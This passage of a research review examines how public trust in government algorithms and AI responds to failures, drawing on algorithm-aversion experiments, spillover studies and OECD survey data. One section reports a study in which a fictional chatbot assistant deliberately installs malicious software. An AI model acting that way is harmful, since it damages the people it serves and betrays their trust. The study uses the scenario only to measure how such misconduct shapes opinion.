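Dietvorst's participants had to choose between the model and a person. People in many jobs instead receive advice and decide how far to follow it. *Understanding algorithm aversion* (Prahl and Van Swol, 2017) tested this with forecasting advice and found no general preference for human advisers. But after bad advice, participants reduced their use of automated advice significantly more than their use of human advice. They also said they had much more in common with the human advisers, although they had no relationship with them.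 People may find it easier to excuse a mistake they can imagine making.

Logg, Minson and Moore reported in 2019 that people followed advice more closely when they believed it came from an algorithm than from other people, which they called "algorithm appreciation". MIT's *How we really judge AI* presents their paper and the 2015 one as seemingly at odds. The two conflict less than the names suggest, because Logg and colleagues' participants had not watched the algorithm make mistakes. Most of the airline participants who had seen nothing also chose the model. Logg and colleagues found less appreciation when the alternative was the participant's own estimate, and among people with forecasting expertise. The result for experts again suggests that professionals are harder to persuade than the public.

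People still place high initial trust in machines, including chatbots. Euro Security's *When machines seem more credible than humans* (2026) describes a study by researchers at Waterloo and University College London in which people rated answers from systems such as ChatGPT as more credible than human answers with identical content. A new government system may therefore start with more trust than it deserves and lose that trust quickly.

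How quickly people lose trust in an algorithm that errs may depend on whether they think it can improve. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants rated a human forecaster clearly better than the model at learning from mistakes. Berger and colleagues tested the importance of this belief in 2021. Their participants relied equally on unfamiliar human and algorithmic advisers, but relied less on the algorithm than on the human after seeing both err. This gap closed when the algorithm visibly improved over time. A belief that AI cannot learn may also help explain why people generalise its errors to other systems, according to *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (2026).

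The belief that an algorithm cannot improve after a mistake is sometimes correct for government algorithms. Robodebt's averaging rule could not improve unless staff rewrote it, and for years they did not. A risk-scoring model can improve if staff retrain it on corrected cases, but an agency would have to show that the improvement lasts. Amsterdam's Smart Check did better after its team reweighted the data, but then failed in the live pilot.

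Giving people some control also helps. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. *Interaction Context is Key* (2025), a meta-analysis of 32 experiments, put the average benefit of this and other remedies at 0.23, a small effect. Australia, however, took away assessors' power to overrule the results of its aged-care tool. Restoring that power would probably make the assessors more comfortable with the tool. It is unclear whether it would reassure the older people they assess, since the experiments gave control to the person using the forecast.

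### Reasons to be lenient

Some people judge an AI less harshly because they doubt it controlled what happened. Jones-Jang and Park (2023), in *How do people react to AI failure?*, gave 541 Americans stories with bad endings. In one, a patient died two weeks after brain surgery. In the other, the reader lost a lawsuit over stolen life savings. The surgeon or the jury was either human or an "AI Robot".

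People expected an AI to perform consistently, and were harsher when it seemed not to. They also thought that an AI had less control over the outcome than a human would, which made them more forgiving. Overall, they judged the AI more harshly, rating it 2.28 on a five-point scale of fairness, compared with 2.72 for the humans.

That gap may not be a reaction to failure. Jones-Jang and Park had no group that read about a successful operation or a won lawsuit, so participants may have thought a robot jury unfair from the start. The stories also describe bad outcomes but no clear mistake. Patients can die after good surgery, and people with weak cases lose in court.

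Results also depend on what researchers measure. In *Why human mistakes hurt more?*, Qin, Zhou and Zhong report an experiment with 250 people in which human errors provoked stronger negative emotions than AI errors, whether the errors were minor or serious. Yet Cambridge Judge Business School's *Healthcare's AI problem isn't technology, it's trust* describes research in which people assigned more responsibility, and were more willing to take legal action, when AI had been involved in a hospital accident than when only a doctor had. These findings can both be true, because someone may feel little anger at a machine and still want to sue the hospital that used it. Ozer and colleagues' drunk-driving experiments found no overall difference between bad advice from an algorithm and bad advice from a person, which is another reason not to assume that people always judge algorithms more harshly.

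### Whether aversion has faded

Several research teams have pooled experiments that compare people's responses to AI and to humans. They report results as d, the difference between two group averages divided by the spread of the answers. Researchers usually call a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. A negative d means people responded less favourably to the AI.

Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, combined 440 results from 76,142 participants and found an average effect of −0.21, with negative values indicating aversion to AI. This means that if half of people would rate a human above some mark, about 42% would rate the AI above it. The supplementary results, *DESCRIPTIVE STATISTICS*, show that the aversion shrank from −0.42 in studies from 2015 to 2019 to −0.12 in those from 2020 onwards. In the later period, people judged AI to be about as competent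 as humans (0.02), but their feelings (−0.17) and behaviour (−0.19) towards it remained slightly negative.

*From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) reports a similar average, −0.15, from 287 results, and acceptance in its data rose by about 0.02 a year. Neither analysis can establish how people respond in 2026. The newest publications in Zehnle and colleagues' data date from 2023, so most of the experiments took place before people used chatbots every day.

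A falling average is also a poor guide to benefit offices. Zehnle and colleagues' figure was −0.40 for social welfare and −0.45 for law and public safety, against −0.12 for operations and management, though the welfare figure rests on only 15 results. Li and colleagues found lower acceptance where an AI acts with little human intervention instead of advising (by 0.34), where the task involves moral judgement (0.20) and where it uses sensitive personal data (0.23). If these effects add up, acceptance would be about 0.77 lower for a system that decides fraud cases on its own than for one that gives advice on a neutral subject. Much of the evidence comes from research on consumers, but it is plausible that acceptance of the fraud system would be lower.

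According to MIT's account of another meta-analysis, which covered 163 studies, people tend to prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a human and don't think the decision needs to be tailored to the individual. This may explain the differences. Many would think AI more capable of checking a tax return, but most would think a decision about how much help a person with dementia needs should be tailored to that person.

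Most of the pooled studies compared an AI with a human, so these averages do not measure reactions to error. The closest evidence comes from grouping the results by performance. The average was −0.53 where the AI did worse than the human and −0.11 where it did better, though only 28 of the 440 results involved an AI that did worse. The stronger aversion to AIs that did worse suggests that the small average aversion of recent years could understate how people feel about a system they know has failed. It is not evidence of an unfair reaction, because preferring the better performer is sensible.

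### Mistakes that a person would not make

People also react to the kind of mistake an algorithm makes. Raphael Raux and Bnaya Dreyfuss argue that people judge how hard a task is for an AI by how hard it would be for a human, and then infer too much from the AI's failures at tasks humans find easy. Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* reprints their summary.

Suppose that half of all clerks can assess a complicated claim correctly, but only 5% of clerks who cannot work out someone's age from a date of birth can do so. Someone who sees a program get an age wrong may put its chance of assessing the claim correctly at 5% too. But programs can fail at simple tasks and still do well at hard ones. If the two skills are only weakly related in programs, the right estimate might be 45%. These numbers are invented, but Raux and Dreyfuss found this kind of distortion in laboratory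 experiments, and it led people to make poor choices about when to use AI. The reverse also happens, so people may trust a program too much when it succeeds at something humans find difficult.

In a field experiment, the same researchers used an AI that gave parenting advice. Some of its unhelpful answers were close to what a person might have expected to hear, and others were further off. Both kinds were equally uninformative, but users trusted and used the AI less after the answers that were further off.

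*How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) reports that people judge what an AI can see by what they can see themselves, so they tend to underestimate a detector that misses something they find obvious. Papenmeier and colleagues, cited in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), found that people thought a model less accurate when it erred on tasks labelled "easy" than on tasks labelled "difficult" or "impossible". *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI that does well or badly at one task to do the same at others, even after seeing evidence that it does not. An error on a task that seems easy can therefore lower trust in everything the system does.

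Government scandals often involve obvious errors. Anyone who has seen the payslips can tell that a A$5,200 bill sent to someone who owes nothing is wrong, while a model that is slightly wrong about thousands of people may never make the news. The public probably underestimates what some failed systems could do well. But obvious errors can also reveal problems outside the algorithm, and Robodebt's errors showed how poorly the agency checked its own work.

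### Errors by public servants and by government AI

Very few of these experiments concern government. Coulombe's *Public Opinion on Government Use of Artificial Intelligence* describes an exception, a preregistered survey experiment with 8,000 people in Canada. (Preregistered means that the researchers recorded their plan before collecting the data.) The experiment is part of a project on immigration and new technology that is still in progress, according to Toronto Metropolitan University's *Public Opinion, Immigration and New Technologies*.

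Respondents read two short scenarios. In one, the government used AI for various purposes, to serve either people like the respondent or an out-group. Reactions ranged from mild indifference to broad opposition. In the other, either public servants or an AI made errors, which were either false positives (such as accusing an honest claimant of fraud) or false negatives (such as missing a fraudulent claim). Respondents reacted strongly against the service when the AI made the errors, but did not care which type they were.

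The indifference is the more surprising result, because false accusations harmed Dutch parents and Robodebt's victims, and one might expect the public to find these worse than missed fraud. The sample was large and evenly split, so the experiment could have detected a difference as small as about d = 0.06, and any preference of practical importance should have shown up. If Canadians consider the two errors equally bad, an agency that adjusts its model to accuse fewer honest people but miss more cheats may get no credit for it. People who have been falsely accused would presumably not consider them equal.

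It is harder to say whether Canadians forgive AI less. Coulombe's summary gives no effect sizes, and the scenarios comparing AI with public servants all included a mistake. Respondents who already disliked government AI would have rated the service lower with or without a mistake, and the first scenario drew plenty of opposition even though it involved no errors. Testing error-free versions for both the AI and the public servants would show how much of the reaction comes from the error itself.

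Coulombe found no overall bias in people's support for AI based on whom it served, though bias did appear in particular combinations of use and error. This offers some reassurance that the public will not generally tolerate AI more readily because it is used on others, but it does not rule out such tolerance in a case like the Dutch one, where the harm fell mainly on migrants.

### People who cannot choose who decides

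The forecasting experiments apply better to officials than to claimants. A caseworker who receives a risk score can often follow it or set it aside, much like a participant given a model's forecast, and may see enough cases to learn how often it is wrong. After several false alarms, the caseworker may start to ignore the score, which would limit the harm from a bad model but also lose the benefit of one that is still more accurate than guessing.

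Benefit claimants cannot choose whether an algorithm decides their case, as Longoni and colleagues pointed out. Another meta-analysis, described in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, distinguishes bystanders, who judge advice without acting on it, from decision makers, who must decide whether to follow it. Claimants fit neither group, because the decision affects them directly but the agency has already chosen how to make it. Their distrust would have to show in other ways, such as appealing, complaining or never applying, which an experiment that offers a choice between two forecasters cannot detect.

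Dietvorst's participants also had less at stake than Michigan's claimants. They lost cents when a forecast missed by a few ranks, and some error was unavoidable. The claimants faced heavy penalties over accusations that a phone call might have prevented. People who forgive an unavoidable forecasting error may not forgive such an accusation, whether a person or an algorithm made it.

Participants also watched a series of good and bad forecasts, each shown with the right answer. A claimant typically sees one decision and may never find out whether it was correct. Dietvorst and colleagues expected people to be much more willing to use algorithms whose errors they do not see, so some acceptance of government systems may last only until a journalist or a court reveals how often they fail. People then learn about the failures all at once, without hearing about the successes. The news also reaches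 people who have never dealt with the failed system and will next encounter a different one, whereas Dietvorst's participants judged only the model they had watched.

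## Experiments on trust in other algorithms

In 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants, Longoni and colleagues had some people read that one state's algorithm had failed and others read that an employee had failed. The first group expected more errors from another state's algorithm than the second group expected from another employee, an effect the researchers named algorithmic transference. This is the most direct evidence on spillover between government algorithms. But the studies had no comparison case in which nothing went wrong, so they are better evidence that people generalise differently from algorithms and employees than of how much a failure reduces trust.

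### One state's failure and another state's algorithm

The first study used the story of Tammy Dobbs, the Arkansas woman whose home care fell from 56 hours a week to 32. All 205 participants read a short news article about her. The researchers told some of them, chosen at random, that an algorithm had recalculated her hours, and told the others that a state employee had done it. Everyone then rated how likely an algorithm, or a person, working for Kentucky was to get disability benefits wrong, from 1 (unlikely) to 7 (likely).

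The average rating was 5.32 for Kentucky's algorithm and 4.84 for its employee, a standardized difference of d = 0.36. With a difference of that size, about 64% of the algorithm's ratings would be above the employee's median rating. Other stories had similar or larger gaps.

| Failure in the story | What participants then rated | After an algorithm failed | After a person failed | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
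| Arkansas, home-care hours | Kentucky, disability benefits | 5.32 | 4.84 | 0.36 |
| Britain, Universal Credit | Arkansas, Social Security | 4.81 | 4.30 | 0.35 |
| Michigan, fraud checks on the unemployed | The reader's own state, same task | 5.30 | 4.78 | 0.34 |
| Michigan, unemployment benefits | Arkansas, same task | 5.44 | 4.77 | 0.55 |
| Michigan, benefits for poor families | The reader's own state, same task | 5.24 | 4.24 | 0.63 |
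| A federal bureau, consumer complaints | The reader's own state, same task | 5.32 | 4.40 | 0.65 |
| Allegheny County police, child abuse | Rhode Island police, same task | 5.42 | 4.45 | 0.99 |

Ignorance about technology probably does not cause the gap. One study gave the Michigan fraud story to 202 people who had trained or worked in computing or high technology, and their gap was about as large as the one in the first study. Participants in the study of unemployment benefits also took a 16-question test on AI and algorithms, and high scorers showed the same gap as low scorers. However, people who understand algorithms may still not know which contractor Kentucky used.

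The human versions of the stories are sometimes implausible. In one, a single "poorly trained" person calculates Universal Credit and pushes people across Britain into hunger and debt. One employee could not do that, and a reader who noticed might blame the managers or doubt the story. The software version is easier to believe because an algorithm can handle every claim. Some of the gap between responses to the two versions may therefore come from comparing a whole system with one worker. A fairer comparison would use an office of caseworkers who made the same mistakes.

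In nearly every study, the second algorithm did the same job as the first, so the results concern how one algorithm's failure affects trust in similar ones. The two differed slightly more for participants who read the Universal Credit story, which was about a British benefit for people on low incomes, and then rated an algorithm for American Social Security, but both calculate what the state owes someone. No participants who read about benefits were then asked to rate a hospital's program for reading scans.

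### Whether people think algorithms are all alike

Longoni and colleagues explain the gap by out-group homogeneity. They first checked that people see algorithms as an out-group by asking 300 participants how far various workers and algorithms belonged to the same group as they did. The average rating was 5.34 out of 7 for workers and 1.86 for algorithms. This difference is unsurprising, but it is more doubtful that seeing algorithms as an out-group leads people to see them as all the same.

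The study of unemployment benefits tested whether 502 people saw algorithms as more alike than employees. Participants first predicted whether Arkansas's algorithm, or its employee, would make mistakes. They then rated how similar such algorithms, or such employees, were to one another around the country. The similarity rating was 5.60 for algorithms and 4.46 for employees, a large difference (d = 0.96).

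The researchers then estimated how much of the gap in predictions these similarity ratings explained. They multiplied how much the algorithm story raised perceived similarity by how strongly perceived similarity was associated with predicting failure. This accounted for 0.48 points of the 0.67-point gap, and the remaining 0.19 was small enough to be due to chance. The results did not support a rival explanation, that people might excuse an employee who was having a bad day but blame an algorithm's error on something built into it. Participants' ratings of internal and external causes explained almost none of the gap.

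One weakness of this calculation is that the researchers could not randomly assign the belief that algorithms are alike, only who read about an algorithm. Participants also made their prediction before they rated similarity, so someone who had just predicted that Arkansas's algorithm would fail, knowing only that Michigan's had, might call algorithms similar to justify the prediction.

A further study addressed this by changing the belief directly. Some of its 403 participants read a note explaining that states rely on different contractors and that the resulting algorithms "share very few similarities". Without the note, ratings of expected failure were 5.28 for the second algorithm and 4.39 for the second employee. With it, they were 4.64 and 4.45, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The note lowered expectations of failure for the algorithm but barely changed them for the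 employee.

This is good evidence that perceived similarity matters, but it does not show that people were irrational. A reader who knows nothing about government contracts may sensibly suspect that Michigan and Arkansas bought the same software, but would not suspect that they employ the same clerk. When the note removed the grounds for suspicion, readers revised their ratings in the right direction, as a sensible citizen would have done in the earlier example of shared checks. Longoni and colleagues suggest the generalising may be unwarranted because American agencies' systems have little in common, but most of their participants had no way of knowing that.

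After a scandal elsewhere, an agency could apply this finding by publishing who built its own system, what data it was built on, and how it differs from the one that failed. The effect would probably be smaller than in the study, where the note was blunt and came from researchers with nothing to defend. The same note would be false if two cities had bought the same product, and distrust spilling over from one city's system to the other's would then be justified.

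### Putting a person in charge of the decision

In a study of human oversight, 304 people learned that most of Michigan's calculations of disability benefits had been wrong. Two groups read that an algorithm had made the calculations and then rated an algorithm for Ohio. One group was told that Ohio's algorithm would decide alone, and the other that it would make only an initial calculation and a person would make the final decision. A third group read that an employee had made Michigan's calculations and then rated another employee.

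Participants rated the likelihood of error at 5.39 for the algorithm acting alone, 4.30 for the algorithm with a person in charge, and 4.60 for the employee. The difference between the first two is large (d = 0.81), while the difference between the last two could be due to chance. Putting a person in charge therefore removed the gap between the algorithm and the employee, at least in these ratings.

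Longoni and colleagues think this happens because people no longer see an algorithm as an outsider when it works with a person, so they stop grouping it with the one that failed. But participants may have expected the human reviewer to catch mistakes. They might have rated the supervised algorithm as less likely to make mistakes even if they had never heard of Michigan, and the study had no comparison group that could rule this out. The story also didn't say how much time, information or authority the reviewer would have, so participants had to assume that the review was worth something. The result doesn't show whether real oversight catches errors.

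Human involvement may also change who takes the blame when the second system fails. In *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence*, when a technician working with an AI failed, trust clearly fell only in the technician, not in the AI or the team. If benefit offices are similar, a caseworker who signs off an algorithm's decisions could protect the algorithm's reputation at the expense of their own.

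### Applying for benefits and trusting an agency

Participants in three of the studies also rated whether they would apply for help if they needed it and their state used either an algorithm or a person to handle claims. Higher scores mean less willingness to apply. Participants in a fourth study rated how much they would trust Rhode Island's police department if it used either an algorithm or a person to monitor and prevent child abuse. Higher scores in that study mean more trust.

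| Outcome, from 1 to 7 | After an algorithm failed | After a person failed | Difference | Part that runs through expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwillingness to apply for disability benefits | 3.15 | 2.63 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Unwillingness to apply for family benefits | 3.97 | 2.93 | 1.04 | 0.31 |
| Unwillingness to seek consumer protection | 4.36 | 3.56 | 0.80 | 0.19 |
| Trust in the police department | 2.52 | 4.02 | 1.50 | 0.36 |

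Readers of the algorithm stories were less willing to apply in every case. In a nationally representative sample asked about disability benefits, the effect was small (d = 0.27), and both groups still leaned towards applying. The effect was about twice as large among 201 people who were asked about family benefits and who had children under 18 or were expecting a child. That group is closer to the people who would claim, though the study did not require them to be poor.

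As the last column shows, participants' belief that the second algorithm would make mistakes accounts for only a quarter to a third of the difference. It should account for most of the difference if transference were the main reason for their reluctance. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because each study measured expected errors with a single question, and imprecise measures make this kind of estimate too low. Even so, much of the reluctance seems to have another source. Participants may not want an algorithm to handle their claim, regardless of what happened in Michigan.

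The drop in trust in the police was the largest effect (d = 1.13). Longoni and colleagues take it as a warning about trust in government, but they asked only about a department that uses an algorithm in cases of suspected child abuse. Someone could object to that use of an algorithm and still trust the same officers to investigate a burglary.

All of these answers are also intentions, and participants gave them within minutes of reading the story. *Moral Spillover in Human-AI Interaction* (Manoli and Pauketat, 2023), a review of research on how attitudes and habits spread, cites a meta-analysis in which taking up one green habit made people intend to take up others but did not necessarily lead them to do it. With benefits, intention and action could differ in either direction, since need may drive reluctant people to apply and willing people may give up halfway through the form.

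### What participants thought beforehand

Longoni and colleagues report no group that rated the second algorithm or employee without first reading about a failure, so their results can't show how much each failure changed the ratings. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people who had read nothing would give Kentucky's algorithm a 4.5 and Kentucky's employee a 4.0. If either failure added 0.8, the ratings would become 5.3 and 4.8, almost exactly the result of the first study. Both failures would then have had the same effect, and the gap would only reflect a lower opinion of algorithms from the start. But the same result would appear if both began at 4.5, and the algorithm's failure added 0.8 and the employee's only 0.3.

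Several findings suggest that earlier opinions explain part of the gap. Zehnle and colleagues found an aversion to AI in social welfare (0.40, based on few results) that was about as large as the gaps in the first three rows of the table of stories. Few of the experiments they collected involved an AI that had done badly.

In another study, which had 400 participants, the gap was larger among people who were less comfortable with technology. Before reading the Universal Credit story, participants said how far they agreed with statements such as "Technology always seems to fail at the worst possible time". The gap was statistically detectable only for people who scored above 3.17 on the five-point discomfort scale, a little below the average of 3.41. People who dislike technology probably already expected more errors. Their dislike may also have made them generalise more. Manoli and Pauketat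 cite a study in which contact with one robot worsened attitudes to all robots among people who already viewed robots negatively.

In three of the studies, the researchers told participants that 35% to 40% of all benefit calculations are wrong, so that everyone would start with the same belief about error rates. This only partly works, because the figure covers all calculations together. A participant could accept it and still believe that algorithms make most of the errors.

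The note about different contractors answers the objection better. It gave no information about how accurate algorithms are, so if a low opinion of algorithms had caused the whole gap, the gap should have remained. With the note, it shrank from 0.89 to 0.19 points. Because each group had only about 100 people, the true remaining gap could still be half a point, so earlier opinions could explain a good part of the original difference, but probably not all of it.

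People's sense of what is normal may also affect how harshly they judge mistakes. In two studies with 1,199 people, *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors* found that the tendency to judge an algorithm's mistakes more harshly than a person's shrank or disappeared when the description presented algorithms as the usual decision-makers. Most people still expect a person to decide on disability benefits. As agencies automate more of this work, the difference could shrink even if the algorithms get no better. Wording also matters a little. In *How Terminology Affects Users’ Responses to System Failures*, average trust after a mistake was 67 for a system called AI and 63 for one called an algorithm, the word used in most of the government stories.

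### A chatbot's misconduct and a neutral comparison

Manoli and colleagues included a control group, which read about an office assistant that installed ordinary software instead of malicious software. All participants then rated from 1 to 7 how likely others of that kind were to behave badly, for instance by breaking the law. The first study, with 720 participants, asked about chatbot assistants or human assistants. The second, with 684, asked about all AIs and all humans.

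| Group that participants rated | After neutral conduct | After misconduct | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 | 1.19 |
| Human assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 | 0.82 |
| All AIs | 2.51 | 3.61 | 1.10 |
| All humans | 4.05 | 4.15 | 0.10 |

One chatbot's misconduct clearly made people think worse of chatbots in general. Negative views rose by 1.19 points, a large effect (roughly d = 0.9, judging by the reported standard errors). The misconduct also made people less likely to expect chatbots to act well or to think they deserve moral concern. This is firmer evidence of spillover than the government studies provide, because those studies had no neutral group.

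Ratings of human assistants in general also worsened after one behaved badly. Their rating for bad behaviour rose less than that of chatbots, but a difference this large would occur by chance about 7 times in 100 if there were no true difference. Manoli and colleagues therefore found no clear asymmetry, unlike the government studies, though their result does not rule one out. The human culprit's own rating for bad behaviour also rose more than the chatbot culprit's, by 2.63 points compared with 1.90. The increase for chatbots in general was thus more than 60% of the increase for the culprit, compared with about 30% for human assistants. The researchers did not test this comparison, but it fits the idea that people see chatbots as more alike.

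The asymmetry became clear only with broader groups. An AI's misconduct raised suspicion of all AIs by 1.10 points, while a human's misconduct barely changed opinions of humans in general. Because every participant rated both AIs and humans, the researchers could also check that the AI story had not simply made readers think worse of everyone.

This study differed from the first in three ways, any of which could explain the different result: the dishonest assistant had a name, Ezal; participants compared AIs and humans side by side; and the human group was all humans rather than only personal assistants. People have a lifetime of experience with other humans, so one dishonest assistant is unlikely to change their opinion of humans in general. Manoli and colleagues suspect that people lack the experience to have an equally settled opinion of AIs. The narrower comparison with personal assistants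 is more useful for benefit offices, because a citizen who hears of a failed caseworker would generalise to other caseworkers rather than to humans in general.

These figures also show why a neutral group matters. In the first study, people who read about misconduct rated chatbots and human assistants 0.44 points apart, close to the 0.48 gap in the Arkansas study. Only 0.07 points of that gap existed beforehand, so attributing it to earlier opinions would have been mostly wrong. In the second study, the human's misconduct hardly spread at all, but without a neutral group, the scores of 4.15 for humans and 3.61 for AIs would have suggested that it spread further than the AI's. The government studies had no such group, so they may overstate or understate transference.

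Unlike most government failures, the chatbot's damage to the computers was deliberate, and participants judged its morals. Robodebt's averaging rule had no intentions. People may generalise more readily from malice than from a bad calculation. The researchers also excluded about 18% of recruits, mainly for failing basic questions about the story, so the remaining participants had read it more carefully than most people read the news.

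### Repeat studies and company scandals

A separate team has since found the same asymmetry. In all four experiments in *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which were run in different settings, people generalised more from an AI's error than from a comparable human one. Like the government studies, these experiments compared AI errors with human errors, so they do not show how much of the difference comes from earlier opinions.

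Dai and colleagues explain the effect differently, attributing it to a belief that AI is inflexible and cannot learn from its mistakes. The two explanations suggest different remedies. An agency should explain how its system differs from the one that failed if people think that algorithms are all alike, but it would do better to show what it has corrected since the failure if they think that algorithms never learn. People may hold both beliefs, and no experiment has yet compared the two remedies.

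A later article on digital government probably contains no new data, so it should not count as another replication. Like the 2023 studies, it reports 13 preregistered experiments on algorithmic transference, mostly with Americans, and its theory and findings match theirs. It also describes its contribution as a synthesis of existing evidence.

According to Longoni and colleagues, earlier marketing research by Roehm and Tybout (2006) found that a scandal spreads to competitors if the company is typical of its industry or the scandal concerns something typical of that industry. A problem with Burger King's hamburger meat, for example, could make people think less of Wendy's. If the same holds for government, a fraud model that fails in an ordinary way, by treating a mismatch between two databases as proof of guilt, should damage trust in other fraud models more than one with an unusual defect.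 Generalizing in this way is sensible, since a fault in something typical is more likely to exist elsewhere.

To compare the two kinds of spillover, Longoni and colleagues told 299 people that an algorithm, a person or a brand had miscalculated unemployment benefits. Participants rated how likely another of the same kind was to fail. The averages were 5.14 for algorithms, 4.46 for people and 4.21 for brands, and the difference between people and brands could be due to chance. Participants mostly attributed the brand's failure to human decisions. The brand result partly answers the objection to comparing a whole system with one worker, because a brand is also an organisation, and participants generalised no more from its failure than from a single employee's.

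Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi, however, found in 2021 that people reacted less negatively to a company when an algorithm had caused the harm than when a person had, because they held the algorithm less responsible. The two results are compatible, because a company that blames its software may protect some of its own reputation while damaging the reputation of other organisations' software. The same could happen in government. When Boris Johnson called England's exam model "a mutant algorithm", he was deflecting blame from ministers, and if these experiments are a guide, he may also have damaged the reputation of algorithms used by other public bodies.

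Distrust can also spread between companies that have a real connection, such as a shared supplier. Longoni and colleagues describe how the electronics chain Best Buy hired The Retail Equation, a firm whose algorithm scored shoppers and wrongly banned many of them from returning goods. Customers then sued Best Buy and several other retailers. According to the news report that Longoni and colleagues cite, The Retail Equation supplied several chains, so these customers had a better reason for suspicion than the use of an algorithm alone.

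### Different tasks and later dates

There is much less evidence on far spillover. In *One Bad Apple*, Richardson, Sachin and Schecter (2024) designed an experiment in which people work with several algorithms on different tasks, to test whether one that performs badly makes them less willing to use the others. Biswas and colleagues report that participants did become less willing to use unrelated algorithms. Richardson's team proposed that this happens because people lose faith in what people and AI can achieve together. Biswas and colleagues give no effect size, so it is unclear whether far spillover is weaker than near spillover, as one would expect. The participants had also used the poor algorithm themselves, while most people only read about a government failure.

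In a more realistic field experiment in early 2023, researchers hired Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and surveyed them three times. The first survey asked how much they supported using algorithms instead of human officials for decisions such as granting parole, allocating food stamps and placing police patrols. It also offered two follow-up jobs, one paying $3 and the other $1.

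A few days later, the researchers told the workers which job they had got and whether an algorithm or a member of staff had made the decision. In fact, the researchers had assigned everything at random. In both jobs, the workers rated eight expert comments, which were mostly favourable to AI, mostly unfavourable to it, or about fashion. Four to seven days later, 1,502 of the workers completed the last survey, which appeared to come from a different employer so that they would not connect it with the job.

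Working for an algorithm made no detectable difference to workers' views on government algorithms, such as those used for parole or food stamps, even among workers whom the algorithm had turned down for the better-paid job. Workers did respond to the algorithm in their own job. Those under it were less satisfied with the decision and put less effort into the task.

Compared with workers who had read about fashion, those who had read favourable comments were 12 percentage points more likely to support using AI to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal building, and those who had read unfavourable comments were 8 points less likely. The comments had smaller effects on most other decisions and made little difference on parole, where support was very low from the start.

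Being refused a $2 bonus is much less serious than being falsely accused of fraud, and the workers had no proof that the algorithm had judged them wrongly. The experiment is therefore evidence that mild disappointments with one algorithm have little effect on trust in others, but it doesn't show what a serious injustice would do. The comments are more like news of a scandal, since some of the unfavourable ones warned that AI could discriminate by race. If the pattern holds for real failures, someone who has never claimed a benefit but reads about them in a newspaper may change their mind about government algorithms more than someone with a minor grievance of their own.

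The results also suggest that information about AI can affect opinion for at least several days. None of the government studies tested whether their effects lasted that long. Manoli and colleagues recommend repeating their ratings weeks or months later, but even that would be short compared with a national scandal. Australians were still citing Robodebt seven years after it ended, though politicians and journalists had kept reminding them of it. An experiment in which participants are told the story only once cannot reproduce the effect of those reminders.

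## What opinion surveys can and cannot show

Opinion surveys, unlike experiments, can reach people who have spent years hearing about a real failure. In a large international survey in 2025, countries with famous government algorithm scandals were not consistently among the most sceptical of government AI. The British were among the least confident, but Australians were more confident than average, and the Netherlands was not in the most sceptical group. This is evidence against a large, lasting effect everywhere, since such an effect should have put all three countries among the most sceptical. It can't rule out a moderate effect, because few pollsters asked about government algorithms before the scandals.

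### Six expectations of government AI

In most countries, the OECD ran its survey between September and November 2025. It first explained AI to respondents with everyday examples such as Siri, Alexa and personalised recommendations. It then asked how confident they were, from 0 to 10, that government agencies using AI in the future would achieve each of six outcomes. Any answer of 6 or more counted as confident.

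| Expected outcome | Confident, average across OECD countries |
|---|---|
| Services better tailored to individual needs | 43% |
| Lower costs | 42% |
| Human oversight and final say in critical areas | 37% |
| Fair and unbiased treatment | 35% |
| Openness about how and where agencies use AI | 34% |
| Protection of personal information | 32% |

People were more hopeful about AI's effects on services and budgets than about how fairly or openly agencies would use it. They could have learned this from schemes like Robodebt, which was meant to save money and treated people unfairly. But the OECD found broadly the same pattern across countries, so a domestic scandal isn't needed to explain it.

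On average, 22% of people were confident about five or six of the outcomes, 19% about three or four, 25% about one or two, and 35% about none. The OECD calls the last group "very skeptical", which overstates what their answers mean. On each question, up to a quarter of people chose the neutral 5 or "don't know", and neither counts as confident. Someone who answered "don't know" six times is in the same group as someone who is sure that the government will fail on all six.

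Older people's doubts probably concern AI more than government. Among those aged 50 and over, 41% were confident about none of the outcomes, compared with 24% of people under 30, yet older people trust their national government slightly more than younger people do. Lack of familiarity with AI may be part of the reason for their doubts. Only about one in ten of the people who knew least about AI were confident about five or six outcomes, compared with three in ten of those who felt able to explain AI to others.

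### Countries with and without a famous scandal

More than 40% of people were in the "very skeptical" group in Bulgaria, Estonia, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Norway, Slovakia and the United Kingdom. Of these countries, only the UK had one of the best-known algorithm failures, the algorithm used to set exam grades in 2020. Even there, the scepticism could come from the Post Office scandal, in which faulty accounting software led to the wrongful prosecution of hundreds of people who ran local branches. That software did not use AI, but someone who distrusts official computer systems because of it might give the same survey answers as someone who remembers the exam grades.

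Australia scored above the OECD average on all six measures, according to a press release from its Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, *New OECD survey shows highest ever levels of trust in Australia's public* (2026). The Netherlands took part in the survey but is not on the OECD's list of the most sceptical countries, so its share of sceptical respondents was probably no higher than 40%. The United States, where MiDAS and COMPAS were used, is not among the 33 member countries named in the OECD's *Trust steadies but people still do not feel heard* (2026).

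Three countries with scandals are too few for a good test. A scandal may also have lowered confidence from a high starting point, so Australians might have been even more confident without Robodebt. The ranking still suggests that a famous failure is neither necessary nor sufficient for widespread scepticism.

Confidence in regulation fits the ranking better. The OECD also asked people how likely their government was to regulate new technologies appropriately. On average, 42% thought it likely, but only 33% did in Estonia, 30% in Ireland, 28% in Slovakia and 26% in Latvia, all in the sceptical group. The share was 54% in Korea and 60% in Switzerland, the two countries that the OECD singles out as unusually positive about government AI. Australia also reached 54%, at least 5 points more than in 2023. People who expected appropriate regulation were confident in 0.75 more of the six outcomes,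 on average, than otherwise similar people. No other aspect of government that the OECD measured had as strong a link with confidence in these outcomes.

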